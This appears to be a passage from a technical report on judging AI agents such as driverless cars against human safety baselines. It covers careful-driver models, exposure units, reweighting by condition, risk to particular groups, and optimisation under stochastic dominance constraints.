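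People described careful and competent driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and showing consideration, and rarely in terms of casualty figures. When the consultants presented a road incident, participants seldom accepted any excuse, and they said a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. By that reasoning, a careful and competent driver never has a lapse, so no real group of people could supply the data for this baseline.

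### The ideal attentive driver

Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced a software model of such a driver, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). Engineers simulate how the model would respond to a dangerous situation and compare the result with what the automated vehicle does.

According to The Robot Report, the model's response time begins when something on the road would surprise a driver. It varies with how the situation develops. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo fits these times to people who had their eyes on the road when the conflict arose. Changing one parameter, the intercept, is much like choosing a different percentile of human drivers. Waymo uses a smaller intercept, and so a faster reference driver and a stricter standard, for conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable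 road users than for conflicts with other vehicles.

This baseline is demanding, engineers can apply it before release, and it puts the vehicle and the human in the same situation. But *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which applies the model to reconstructed fatal collisions, says that such a driver "does not exist in the human population". The baseline also covers only the last part of a crash. The paper explains that the model inherits the automated vehicle's behaviour before the conflict, so if the vehicle approaches a crossing too fast, the reference driver starts at the same speed.

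The harm curve per mile depends on both stages:

P(harm ≥ h in a mile) = Σ r_c · P(harm ≥ h | conflict c),

where r_c is the rate at which the driver gets into conflicts of type c. NIEON supplies a human figure for the conditional probability and none for r_c. Suppose that people get into 100 conflicts per million miles and crash in 2% of them, while a vehicle gets into 300 and crashes in 1%. The vehicle responds better than people do and still has three crashes to their two. Beating NIEON is good evidence about a vehicle's reactions, but a rule about harm per mile needs a separate comparison of how often conflicts arise.

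### The realistic alternative to the agent

Some baselines are based on what would happen without the agent. Thatcham Research, a British centre for vehicle safety and insurance research, suggested to the Law Commissions that automated vehicles should match a competent driver using the most advanced driver assistance available in Britain. This would remove the "risk subsidy" in the emergency-braking example, because both vehicles would have the same equipment. Analysts could approximate this baseline by comparing vehicles of similar age and specification. But few people may own the latest equipment, so the record of people driving with it is short.

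Others told the Commissions that an automated bus should be as safe as other buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole, and that automated motorway driving should be as safe as human motorway driving. The most specific baseline is the people whose work the agent will take over, and it best predicts how deployment will change total harm. In the opening example, a system with 1.5 serious crashes per million miles prevents 9.5 crashes for every million miles it takes over from risky drivers, but adds half a crash for every million it takes over from careful ones.

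The safety record of the people an AI agent replaces is a limited guide to what others may fairly demand. A firm with reckless drivers could meet this baseline with a machine that also drives dangerously, and pedestrians would be guaranteed no more safety than the old drivers gave them. It is also not known in advance which drivers will switch to automated driving. An employer who knows the records of the people being replaced can sensibly use them as the baseline, provided that a public minimum also applies.

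Another alternative is a person assisted by AI. If an organisation is choosing between an autonomous agent and a person who uses the same model as an adviser, then comparing the agent with an unaided person credits autonomy with a benefit that advice alone might bring. The assisted baseline could also be worse than the unaided one, since people may stop checking a tool that is usually right. Only a trial of the combination can tell, ideally one that assigns similar tasks at random to assisted people, unaided people and the agent. Such a trial can estimate common harms well but will see few catastrophes. (Baselines for clinicians and office workers raise further problems, which belong with those applications.)

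### Why crash records cannot isolate careful drivers

To measure careful driving, an analyst must exclude both the crashes and the miles of drivers who were not careful, but crash records do not contain the miles. The Law Commissions mentioned a baseline that removes deaths and injuries caused by drivers who were unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or over the alcohol limit. In the opening example, removing the risky drivers' crashes but keeping their miles gives 0.9 serious crashes per million miles, which is too low because the careful drivers' actual rate is 1. If the analyst can identify and remove only half of the risky driving, the baseline is too high. The remaining traffic has a rate of 1.53, so the system at 1.5 passes.

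Choosing drivers with clean records doesn't solve the problem either, because some of them were just lucky. Suppose that everyone drives 100,000 miles and crashes occur independently at the rates given. About 90% of the careful drivers and 33% of the risky ones will have no serious crash. The drivers with clean records have a recorded rate of zero, which no agent could match, but over the next 100,000 miles they will average about 1.39 crashes per million miles because nearly 4% of them are risky. Analysts who select people by their record should therefore measure them over a later period, though the baseline will still be well above the careful drivers' rate of 1.

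A workable substitute is to divide the measured average by the safety factor k introduced earlier. With k = 2, the opening example gives the careful drivers' rate. In the running example, k = 2 matches the careful curve at levels 10, 100 and 1,000 and is stricter at level 1. The choice of k has to be based on evidence about how much harm careless people cause. Momentum Transport Consultancy told the Law Commissions that alcohol, drugs, distraction and fatigue account for over 40% of fatalities. If the share were 40%, removing those deaths and the corresponding miles from the average would justify a k of at most 1.67 for fatal harm. The share could differ for minor crashes, so one value of k may not suit the whole curve.

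### Modelled drivers

Regulators can also simulate the careful driver. UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021 for systems that keep a car in its lane, uses models of a "skilled and attentive human driver" to set benchmarks in three types of scenario. Japan proposed one of these models, according to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023). If the model avoids a collision in simulation, the collision counts as preventable, and the automated system must avoid it too.

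The result depends on how closely the scenarios and the driver model match real traffic and real drivers. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares the regulation's models in scenarios from real traffic and in simplified versions of the same scenarios, because the regulation relies on unexamined simplifications. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates how often a skilled and attentive driver could not avoid a collision, but leaves the question of whether its driver model is appropriate to later work. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) still describes quantifying preventable collisions as an important research topic.

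A baseline based on a bad model of human behaviour can be very lenient. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) took a published driver model, trained it on each of 3,279 real lane changes and ran it again in the same conditions. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the others. The model's designers meant it to help automated cars predict other drivers, not to serve as a safety standard, but every modelled baseline should pass the same check. It should also reproduce what people did in situations that were not used to fit it before a regulator holds an agent to it.

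### Behavioural tests and what they lose

The Dutch vehicle authority RDW is considering a different approach for lane-keeping systems. The Department for Transport's 2026 consultation reports that RDW defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the examiner training programme at CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. Assessors would compare the vehicle's driving with various human driving standards. In *Towards Autonomous Driving*, RDW adviser Vroegop (2024) stressed that a vehicle's behaviour must be recognisable, understandable and predictable. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) and Vehicle Certification Agency have also adapted the assessment framework for driving examiners into competencies for automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes.

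These tests can be used before release, can detect dangerous habits that have not yet hurt anyone, and assess driving in the terms that workshop participants used. Some participants themselves proposed the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and Cycling UK told the Law Commissions that a vehicle should never drive in a way that would lose a learner points.

But driving tests do not measure harm. DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* (2025) describes a drive of about 45 minutes for would-be examiners, with one reversing manoeuvre. The road-safety institute SWOV says the ordinary Dutch practical test takes about 35 minutes. A 45-minute drive at 20 miles an hour covers 15 miles, and at the rates in the opening example, DVSA would need about 6,000 such drives to expect one serious crash from a risky driver. Automated vehicles can undergo far more testing than this, but evidence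 of good conduct still doesn't provide the exceedance curve needed to check dominance.

A driving test for people also relies on the assumption that someone who handles ordinary traffic well will cope with most situations the examiner never sees. This is reasonable for people because they share eyesight, reflexes and years of experience outside the car. A machine may drive without a mistake for thousands of miles and then fail to recognise an overturned lorry. Evidence that people who score well have fewer crashes would therefore not show that the same is true of machines.

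More detailed scoring can help. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) proposes deriving the ranges of driving parameters that correspond to competent people and reporting where a human or artificial driver needs to improve. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that applies the same criteria to single scenarios and to overall behaviour, before and after release. If regulators collected such scores along with data on later crashes, they could learn which behaviours predict harm. Until then, they should use behavioural tests to decide whether an agent may begin a limited deployment, and measured harm to decide whether the deployment may grow.

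### Error in the baseline

Rules often state the human rate as if it were known exactly. If the ten human catastrophes in the running example came from a sample of 100,000 tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 4.8 to 18.4 per 100,000. Agent A's rate of ten per 100,000 could then be anywhere from just over half the human rate to about twice it.

Narrowing the baseline to careful people makes the estimate even less precise. They do 80,000 of those tasks and cause four of the catastrophes, which gives an interval from 1.4 to 12.8 per 100,000. To estimate their rate with a standard error of 10%, analysts would need about 100 catastrophes, or two million careful tasks. They can pool data from more places and years, but this mixes in conditions that differ from the agent's. The drafter has to choose between a small sample of the people the baseline is meant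 to describe and a larger, less representative one, and should report both results where they disagree.

A certification test should count this uncertainty against the agent, since the test starts from the assumption that the agent is riskier. More data won't remove systematic errors, such as missing reports of minor crashes. For the lightest contacts, there may be no comparable human data.

### Frozen and moving baselines

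A frozen baseline uses the human record from a stated period, which gives developers a fixed target. It is harmless if people do not improve, and *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) described aggregate human driving performance as "essentially stagnant". But the British government aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024, according to the Department for Transport's consultation. If traffic stayed constant and human drivers achieved this reduction everywhere, a system that only matched the old baseline would be almost three times as dangerous as the human drivers around it.

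The Law Commissions were somewhat attracted to a standard that tightens on a schedule. Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested to them that vehicles start about 5% safer than people and improve by another 5% every other year. The total after ten years would be about 30%, less than half of the British target, so a scheduled standard can also fall behind human progress.

A baseline that follows current human performance avoids this but can become too lenient. If agents take over the easy tasks, people keep the hard ones, and their harm per task rises even though they are no less careful. People may also lose skill through lack of practice. In either case, updating the baseline automatically would let agents cause more harm. Once agents do nearly all the work, there may be no current human record to follow.

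It is better to adjust the baseline for the mix of tasks and let it move only downward. At each level of harm, the agent's probability of exceeding that level must then be no higher than the lowest probability established for humans so far. The regulator should update the baseline only after several years of consistent data, because the lowest of many noisy annual figures will keep falling by chance. Developers also need notice of each change and a stated period to bring agents already in service into compliance.

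### Who gains from a weak baseline

Someone has a financial interest in every choice described so far. A developer gains from a baseline that includes all drivers, old cars or dangerous roads, or from a reference model with a slow response time, because these are easier to beat. The choice of place can matter as much as any of these. The Law Commissions noted that some American states and EU countries have road death rates over four times Britain's, and that the developer Mobileye had used American drivers for its comparison. A system could match drivers in such a state and still kill people at four times the British rate. The Commissions therefore recommended comparing systems with drivers in Great Britain.

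Incumbents have the opposite incentive. A taxi drivers' association could ask for a standard based on the top 5% of drivers, which most of its own members would not meet. One way to expose this is to apply the proposed baseline to the people now doing the job and publish how many would pass.

Workshop participants opposed letting manufacturers set the standard or assess themselves. The regulator should decide which people, places, vehicles and dates the baseline covers, and what it excludes, before seeing the agent's results. An independent body should hold the data. The regulator should also require results against the local average as well as the chosen baseline. In the opening example, the developer would have to report that its system is 25% better than the average driver and 50% worse than the careful driver, and could not advertise the first figure alone.

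## Choosing the harm scale, the unit of exposure and the groups compared

Two assessors who agree on the agent, the human baseline and the ordering can still reach opposite verdicts if they put different numbers on the harms, count exposure in different units, or compare people and agents that work in different conditions.

### What each ordering needs from the harm scale

An ordinal scale only ranks harms, while a cardinal scale also measures how much worse one is than another. American crash records use an ordinal scale called KABCO, which runs from K for a death to O for no injury. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, classify each crash by its worst injury, so a crash that kills ten people counts the same as one that kills one. They also warn that states define the non-fatal categories differently.

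First-order dominance depends only on how the harms are ranked, so its verdicts stayed the same when the assessors rescored the four harm sizes from 1 to 4. Averages are more sensitive to the scores chosen. According to *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019), which concerns surveys that score happiness in a few ordered steps, two means keep the same order under every rescoring that preserves the ranking only if one distribution has first-order dominance over the other. A comparison of average scores on a five-point severity scale is therefore weak evidence unless first-order dominance also holds.

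Second-order dominance needs sizes, because the expected excess subtracts a threshold from each harm. Suppose that assessors decide that harms of size 10 in the running example should count as 60, for people and agents alike. The expected excess per 100,000 tasks becomes:

| Threshold t | 0 | 1 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 27,000 | 25,750 | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| Agent B | 21,600 | 20,670 | 1,200 | 0 |

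Agent B still has second-order dominance and still fails the first-order test. With the other sizes fixed, no value between 1 and 100 would change either result.

People now cause 1.25 times as much total harm as agent B, down from 2.6 times, so agent B no longer meets a safety factor of 2.5. Its violation under almost dominance rises from 6% to 32%, above the 10% limit. If the assessors also lower the value of a catastrophe from 1,000 to 400, agent B causes more total harm than people (21,600 against 21,000) and fails second-order dominance too. Where the sizes of the harms are disputed, the rule should state a range for each and require the agent to pass at every value in that range.

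Comparing the differences between harms requires more information than ranking them, but less than giving them exact sizes. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, allow statements such as "this difference matters at least as much as that one", and require the better option to do at least as well under every scoring consistent with those statements. A slightly stronger statement would settle the case of agent B without putting a number on either difference. If everyone agrees that the step from size 100 to a catastrophe matters at least eight times as much as the step from the lightest harm to the next, then agent B's ten fewer catastrophes matter at least as much as its 80 extra tasks at the lower level.

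### Several kinds of harm

An office agent might injure someone, lose money or leak private records, and these harms have no natural common ranking. One solution is a weighted score, which requires deciding how bad a leaked medical file is compared with a broken wrist. Jansen and colleagues would avoid such scores unless the weights come from the problem, because the choice of method can heavily influence the ranking.

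The other solution is to require dominance in each kind of harm separately. This needs no exchange rate between harms, but it can miss harms that occur in the same task. Suppose that in 100,000 tasks people cause 100 injuries and 100 data leaks, never both in the same task. Over the same number of tasks, an agent causes 90 of each, all in the same 90 tasks. It passes both comparisons with 10% fewer of each harm, but 90 of its tasks cause both harms and none of the human tasks do. If an injury and a leak each score 1, the agent's total is 180 and the human total is 200. But the agent fails even second-order dominance on the combined score, because the amounts by which its task scores exceed 1 add up to 90, while the human sum is zero.

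A joint test looks at all kinds of harm at once. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) defines it through a coupling, a way of pairing outcomes from two distributions. An agent passes only if its tasks can be paired with human tasks so that the agent's task causes no more harm of any kind in any pair. The agent with 90 double harms fails because the human baseline has no double harms to pair with them.

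Rioux and colleagues object that reducing several metrics to one score ignores how the metrics depend on each other. This is a strong objection to adding up averages, but a weaker one to calculating a score for each task and then comparing the whole distribution of scores, which did detect the double harms above.

A simpler joint rule would pass the agent with 90 double harms. Under this rule, for any pair of limits, the agent must be at least as likely as people to stay within both. The agent passes because 99,910 of its tasks cause no harm at all, compared with 99,800 human tasks. In one dimension, first-order dominance guarantees the approval of everyone who prefers more to less. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) proves that this guarantee does not hold in several dimensions when dominance is defined by joint probabilities of this kind.

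Passing a separate test for each kind of harm is enough if the kinds of harm occur independently of one another, both for people and for the agent. Independence seems unlikely for a software agent, since one careless command can both delete records and expose them. A sensible rule would apply second-order dominance to a combined harm score for each task, repeat the comparison with several sets of weights on the harms, and add a separate first-order limit for any harm that people refuse to trade off against others, such as death.

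### Miles, trips, tasks and years

The unit of exposure can also change the result. If a driverless car has 10% fewer crashes per mile than people but takes routes that are 20% longer to avoid difficult turns, it has 8% more crashes per trip. A software company could cut its agent's average harm per task by 90% by splitting each repair into ten tasks. The unit should therefore be something the customer wants done, such as a journey or a working repair, because the developer cannot multiply these at will.

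The two rates must also count the same thing, either crashes or crashed vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues found that earlier studies had often compared the number of automated vehicles in crashes with the number of human crashes. If every human crash involves two cars, one crash per million vehicle miles means two crashed cars per million. An automated fleet with 1.5 crashed cars per million miles looks 50% worse than human drivers when compared with their crash rate, but it is 25% better when compared with their rate of crashed cars.

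Even with the right unit, a cheap agent's extra volume can outweigh its lower risk per task. Suppose that people do 100,000 tasks a year and that agent A does three times as many:

| Tasks a year with harm of at least | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, 100,000 tasks | 1,250 | 250 | 50 | 10 |
| Agent A, 300,000 tasks | 1,530 | 330 | 90 | 30 |

Agent A is no riskier than the human baseline per task at any level of harm, but it causes more harm per year at every level because it does 200,000 more tasks. Whether the extra harm counts against the agent depends on what those tasks replaced. If nobody would otherwise have done them, both the harm and the benefit are new, but if they replaced something more dangerous, total harm may have fallen. Under a first-order rule with a safety factor of k, an agent can do up to k times as many tasks as humans without raising the expected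 yearly count of harms at any level above the human count, so a regulator that expects volume to triple could set k at 3.

None of this is possible without exposure data, which few operators of driverless cars publish. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) avoids the problem by comparing what share of each group's crashes is of each type. In American federal reports for 2021 to 2024, the share of crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path was between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large. These figures suggest where the two kinds of driver differ, but as Jang says, they cannot show which kind crashes more often. A fleet that had every type of crash ten times as often as people do would still have the same mix of crashes. Regulators should require operators to publish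 exposure data as a condition of authorisation.

### When the overall figure reverses the result

An agent that passes in every condition also passes overall if it works in the same mix of conditions as people. With different mixes, the overall figure can mislead in either direction. Take these rates of serious crashes per million miles:

| | Cities | Motorways | Share of miles on motorways | Overall |
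|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4 | 1 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Agent | 5 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.95 |

The agent looks 62% better overall, though it is 25% worse in cities. Conversely, an agent with rates of 3 in cities and 0.8 on motorways does better than people in both places. But if it does 90% of its driving in cities, its overall rate is 2.78 and it looks 11% worse than people overall.

Tesla's safety reports showed a crash rate 43% lower for Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, than for Teslas using only active safety features. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, used a separate driving study to estimate that 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of miles driven with only active safety features. After he adjusted for this difference, Autopilot's crash rate was 10% lower.

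### Reweighting the comparison

The usual correction reweights the human record by combining the human curves for each condition in the agent's proportions. In the table's example, people driving the agent's mix of conditions would have 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 serious crashes per million miles, so the agent's advantage falls from 62% to 27%. Reweighting the agent's record to the human mix gives it a rate of 2.75, 10% higher than the actual human rate. Both calculations are correct, but the first estimates how people would have done on the miles the agent has driven, while the second estimates what would happen if the agent took over all human driving. A regulator needs the second estimate before letting the agent expand.

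Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, applied the first method to 21.9 million miles driven by Waymo, their employer. They divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and weighted the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's mileage there. This raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in the Phoenix area. In Los Angeles the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. The changes span a range because the correction varies with crash severity. A dominance test therefore needs a separate correction at each level of harm, since multiplying the whole human curve by one factor would distort its shape.

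Analysts often lack an agent's results for each condition, so they use the ratio between conditions found in human data. Goodall had to assume that Autopilot's crash rate differed between freeways and other roads by the same factor as ordinary drivers', about two. This assumption fails if an agent is unusually bad in cities. If an analyst knew only the overall rate of 0.95 in the table and used the human ratio of four to one, the agent would appear 27% better than people on the human mix of roads, when it is 10% worse. Developers should therefore have to report results for each condition.

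Time of day also matters. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), its fleet does four times as large a share of its driving overnight as people do. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times the general average, so an unadjusted comparison understates how well the fleet performs. But Waymo also attributes part of the night-time danger to fatigue and drink. If the rule's baseline is careful drivers, matching the hour brings back some of the tired and drunk drivers it was meant to exclude. The adjustment should allow for darkness and for the risk of being hit by a drunk driver, but not for the risk of causing a crash by driving drunk.

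Reweighting still produces an average, and in the table's example the agent keeps a 27% advantage overall despite being worse in cities. To catch that, a rule has to compare the agent with humans in each condition, as the Families for Safe Streets ban on raising any rate in any operating domain does. The conditions have to be broad enough to contain a useful number of incidents. The regulator should define them in advance, because a developer who can redraw them afterwards can hide poor results in one district by combining it with a better one.

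### Risk transfer between groups

An agent can also improve the overall record while moving harm from one group to another. Suppose the running example is about driving, and that 40 of the 50 human cases with harm of at least 100 involve injuries to car occupants and 10 involve injuries to pedestrians. If agent A's 30 cases include 10 with injured occupants and 20 with injured pedestrians, it still has first-order dominance over people, but it doubles the number of severe harms to pedestrians. If it also drives three times as far, that number rises from 10 a year to 60. A low rate per vehicle mile may not protect pedestrians if traffic on their street increases, so their risk should also be measured per year.

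Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission ethics report that recommends that no category of road user face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. A dominance rule can enforce this by comparing harm separately for each group. Koopman and Widen suggest many possible groups, including road workers, children, people with sensory impairments and people with darker skin. The more groups a rule names, the fewer incidents each will have, and the more likely one of them is to look worse by chance.

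Designers can choose how an agent shifts risk between groups. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compared ways of planning a car's movements in simulated traffic. A planner that weighed everyone's risk put slightly more risk on its own car than a selfish planner did, which benefited other road users. A purely altruistic planner produced the highest total risk because it put so much on its own car. A rule that no group may be worse off would block even a good trade if it raised the passengers' risk above the human baseline. The rule is still worth having in most cases, because an agent that is much safer than people overall has room to protect pedestrians without making its passengers worse off than they were with a human driver.

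### Whether a particular person was harmed

Separate curves for each group still compare populations, so they cannot show whether the agent injured someone whom a human would have spared. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, so the two have the same distribution of outcomes and each dominates the other. But the second treatment kills some patients who would have lived without it, 10% of all those treated, and the first kills none.

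Their measure of counterfactual harm is the average amount by which a person ends up worse off than under a default action, counting zero when the person does not. With the human as the default, and X and Y now standing for the harm that the agent and the human would cause in the same task, it is

E[(X − Y)⁺].

This resembles the expected excess, except that the human outcome for that task replaces the fixed threshold. Nobody observes both the agent's and the human's outcomes for the same task. A randomised trial does not solve this, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, because it gives the distribution of outcomes under each option without showing which outcomes belong to the same person. It can only put bounds on the "fraction negatively affected", a term used in *What's the Harm?* (2022). For example, Agent A causes harm of at least 100 in 30 tasks, and people do so in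 50. A human could have stayed below that level in any number of Agent A's 30 tasks, from zero to all 30.

First-order dominance holds exactly when agent and human outcomes can be paired so that the agent never does worse. The real pairing may be different, so an agent that meets this standard may still do worse than the human in some cases.

*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) argues against the counterfactual definition and contrasts it with "interventionist" harm, which compares utility across a population and does not depend on what would otherwise have happened to each person, which cannot be observed. The population view is more practical for licensing a fleet because a regulator can check it. A court deciding whether a driverless car wronged a particular pedestrian needs a reconstruction of that crash and a defensible model of what a human driver would have done, neither of which can be derived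 from the fleet's dominance over human drivers.

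## Optimising a system under a dominance constraint

Once a rule fixes the ordering, the human baseline and the harm scale, several system designs may comply, and the developer will want the most useful one. *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2004) sets out this type of problem and illustrates it with an investor who looks for the best portfolio whose returns dominate a benchmark's.

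For harms, let z stand for the choices the developer controls, such as a robot's top speed or how often a person checks an agent's work. Write f(z) for the system's usefulness and X(z) for the harm it causes in one task. With Y as the human harm, the second-order problem is to

maximise f(z) subject to E[(X(z) − t)⁺] ≤ E[(Y − t)⁺] for every t.

Instead of imposing a dominance constraint, developers often maximise usefulness minus a fixed penalty for harm. Enough extra usefulness can then offset any amount of harm. The constraint prevents this, because no amount of usefulness makes up for a breach at even one harm threshold.

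### Reducing the constraint to a few thresholds

Requiring the condition to hold at every t imposes infinitely many constraints, but if the human baseline contains only finitely many sizes of harm, the developer need only check those sizes. The human expected excess, as before, falls in a straight line between neighbouring human sizes. The agent's expected excess may bend anywhere, since its harms can have other sizes, but it is a convex function of t, so between two neighbouring human sizes it lies on or below the straight line joining its values there. If it is no higher than the human figure at both sizes, it is therefore no higher in between.

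The thresholds must be the sizes of harm that people cause, not those the agent causes. Suppose that people cause a harm of 1 in every task, while an agent causes no harm in half its tasks and a harm of 2 in the other half. At the agent's sizes, 0 and 2, the expected excess is the same for people and the agent. At t = 1, it is 0.5 for the agent and zero for people, so the agent fails the constraint.

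Similar reductions exist for orderings weaker than second-order dominance. *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa, 2025) reduces the constraints to a finite set of test points, using either expectations or risk measures.

In the running example the thresholds are 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The last made no difference to agents A, B and C, which never cause harm above 1,000, but it matters to a developer who is still choosing a design. The human expected excess over 1,000 is zero, so the agent's must be zero too. With a baseline made of recorded cases, an agent therefore fails if it can cause any harm worse than the worst on record, however improbable. An agent that caused a harm of 1,001 once in a billion tasks, and no other harm, would fail. People might well cause such a harm equally often, but a record of 100,000 tasks is too short to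 show it.

One option is to require dominance only for thresholds in a stated range. *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dai, Xue and colleagues, 2022) describes this as common practice, but it can be too lenient. If the thresholds in the running example stopped at 100, the limit at that threshold would be 9,000 units of excess per 100,000 tasks. An agent whose only harms were of size 1,000,000 would comply if it caused no more than about one every 11 million tasks. A drafter who shortens the range should add a separate limit on harms above it, or extend the human baseline with an estimate of the harms people cause beyond those on record.

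### The linear program

Suppose that the developer simulates N scenarios. Scenario i has probability p_i, and design z causes harm h_i(z) in it. The human harm sizes are y_1 to y_m. The excess (h_i(z) − y_j)⁺ is not a linear function of the harm, but one auxiliary variable s_ij for each scenario and threshold gets round this:

s_ij ≥ h_i(z) − y_j and s_ij ≥ 0, for every i and j;

Σ_i p_i · s_ij ≤ E[(Y − y_j)⁺], for every j.

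The first line makes s_ij at least as large as the true excess. If any values of s_ij meet the limits in the second line, the true excesses do too, so these inequalities admit exactly the designs that have second-order dominance over people. When f and every h_i are linear in z, the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

Suppose a delivery robot with a top speed of z km/h causes a harm of 2z in 1% of deliveries and 20z in 0.1%. Human couriers cause a harm of 10 in 1% of deliveries and 100 in 0.2%. If the robot's average harm must not exceed the couriers', then 0.02z + 0.02z ≤ 0.3, which permits speeds up to 7.5 km/h. But the dominance constraint also rules out any harm above 100, the worst on record for the couriers, so 20z ≤ 100 and the robot's top speed can be at most 5 km/h. This lower limit applies even though the robot has severe accidents half as often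 as the couriers.

The program grows quickly. With 1,000 scenarios and 1,000 different human harms, it needs a million auxiliary variables and a million inequalities to define them. Luedtke's *New Formulations for Optimization Under Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, published in 2008, made the program more compact by building on Strassen's theorem, a result about pairing the outcomes of two distributions. If q_j is the probability of human harm y_j, a version for harms is

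h_i(z) ≤ Σ_j π_ij · y_j, Σ_j π_ij = 1, Σ_i p_i · π_ij = q_j, and π_ij ≥ 0.

In each scenario, the system's harm may not exceed a weighted average of the human harms. The last equation makes the total weight on each human harm match how often it occurs. The problem still has a million variables, but only about 3,000 constraints besides the requirement that no weight be negative.

Another approach is to solve the problem with constraints at only a few thresholds, then add one at the threshold where the solution most violates the dominance constraint. These steps are repeated until no violation remains. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2013) develop a method of this kind for second-order dominance constraints in *Exact penalization, level function method, and modified cutting-plane method for stochastic programs*.

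### Why first-order constraints are harder

A first-order constraint limits the probability of reaching each level of harm, and an average of two permissible designs may break it. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Convexification of Stochastic Ordering*, give an example with two equally likely events, which can be restated for harms. Suppose that half of all days are wet, and that people cause a harm of 2 on wet days and none on dry days. One design does the same, and another causes a harm of 2 on dry days and none on wet days. Both have the same harm distribution as people, so both pass. If harm is linear in the design variables, a design halfway between them causes a harm of 1 every day. It fails the first-order test because its probability of causing a harm of at least 1 is 1, compared with one half for people. It passes the second-order test because its average harm equals the human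 average and is spread more evenly across days.

The set of permissible designs is therefore not convex. An optimiser that moves in small steps can get stuck at a poor design, unable to reach a better one without passing through forbidden designs. The usual remedy is a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Let b_ij be 1 if the developer allows scenario i to exceed level y_j, and let M be a number larger than any possible harm:

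h_i(z) ≤ y_j + M · b_ij and Σ_i p_i · b_ij ≤ P(Y > y_j), for every i and j.

The difficulty is choosing which scenarios may exceed which levels. If ten scenarios out of 1,000 may exceed a level, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose them. Solvers avoid trying most of these, but *Valid Inequalities and Restrictions for Stochastic Programming Problems* (2006) describes first-order problems as potentially hard. For discrete second-order problems, linear programming is enough.

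Developers can also solve an easier problem first. *Relaxations of linear programming problems with first order stochastic dominance constraints* (2006) proposes two relaxations based on second-order dominance. In Luedtke's formulation, dropping the whole-number requirement from the first-order program leaves a second-order one. The pairing formula shows why in the case where there are as many scenarios as human records and all are equally likely. If every π_ij must be 0 or 1, each scenario is paired with a single human record that is at least as harmful, which gives first-order dominance. Fractional values allow a scenario to be compared with an average of several records, which gives second-order dominance.

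Dentcheva and Ruszczyński proved that the second-order set is the smallest closed convex set containing every outcome with first-order dominance, provided that the scenarios are equally likely or the uncertainty can be divided into arbitrarily small events. The result can fail with a few scenarios of unequal probability. If one third of days were wet and people caused a harm of 2 on those days and none on the others, the first-order set would already be convex. An agent with a constant harm of 2/3 would pass the second-order test but lie outside that set.

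Requiring first-order rather than second-order dominance can also make a system much less useful. Dai and colleagues re-solved a small investment problem with eight assets, 22 years of returns and a benchmark that returned 10.6% a year on average. The best portfolio with second-order dominance returned 11.00%, and the best with first-order dominance returned 10.65%, so the stricter rule removed seven eighths of the gain over the benchmark. That fraction could be quite different for an AI agent, but a developer can calculate it by solving the problem under each constraint.

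### Mixing two agents

The developer can toss a coin before each task to choose between the wet and dry designs, instead of averaging their settings. The resulting system causes a harm of 2 in half its tasks and none in the rest, as people do, so it meets the constraint. Randomising averages the probabilities of harm rather than the harms themselves, which is what changing the settings does. First-order constraints are linear in the probabilities, so they are easy to optimise under once the developer may randomise.

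Agents B and C show how much this can change. Suppose that a developer sends each task to agent C with probability w and to agent B otherwise, without looking at the task. The mixture's expected excess is (1 − w) times B's plus w times C's. Per 100,000 tasks, second-order dominance requires:

| Threshold t | Expected excess of the mixture | Human limit | Condition on w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,600 + 8,700w | 17,000 | always holds |
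| 1 | 5,670 + 9,495w | 15,750 | always holds |
| 10 | 2,700 + 12,150w | 13,500 | w ≤ 0.89 |
| 100 | 13,500w | 9,000 | w ≤ 2/3 |

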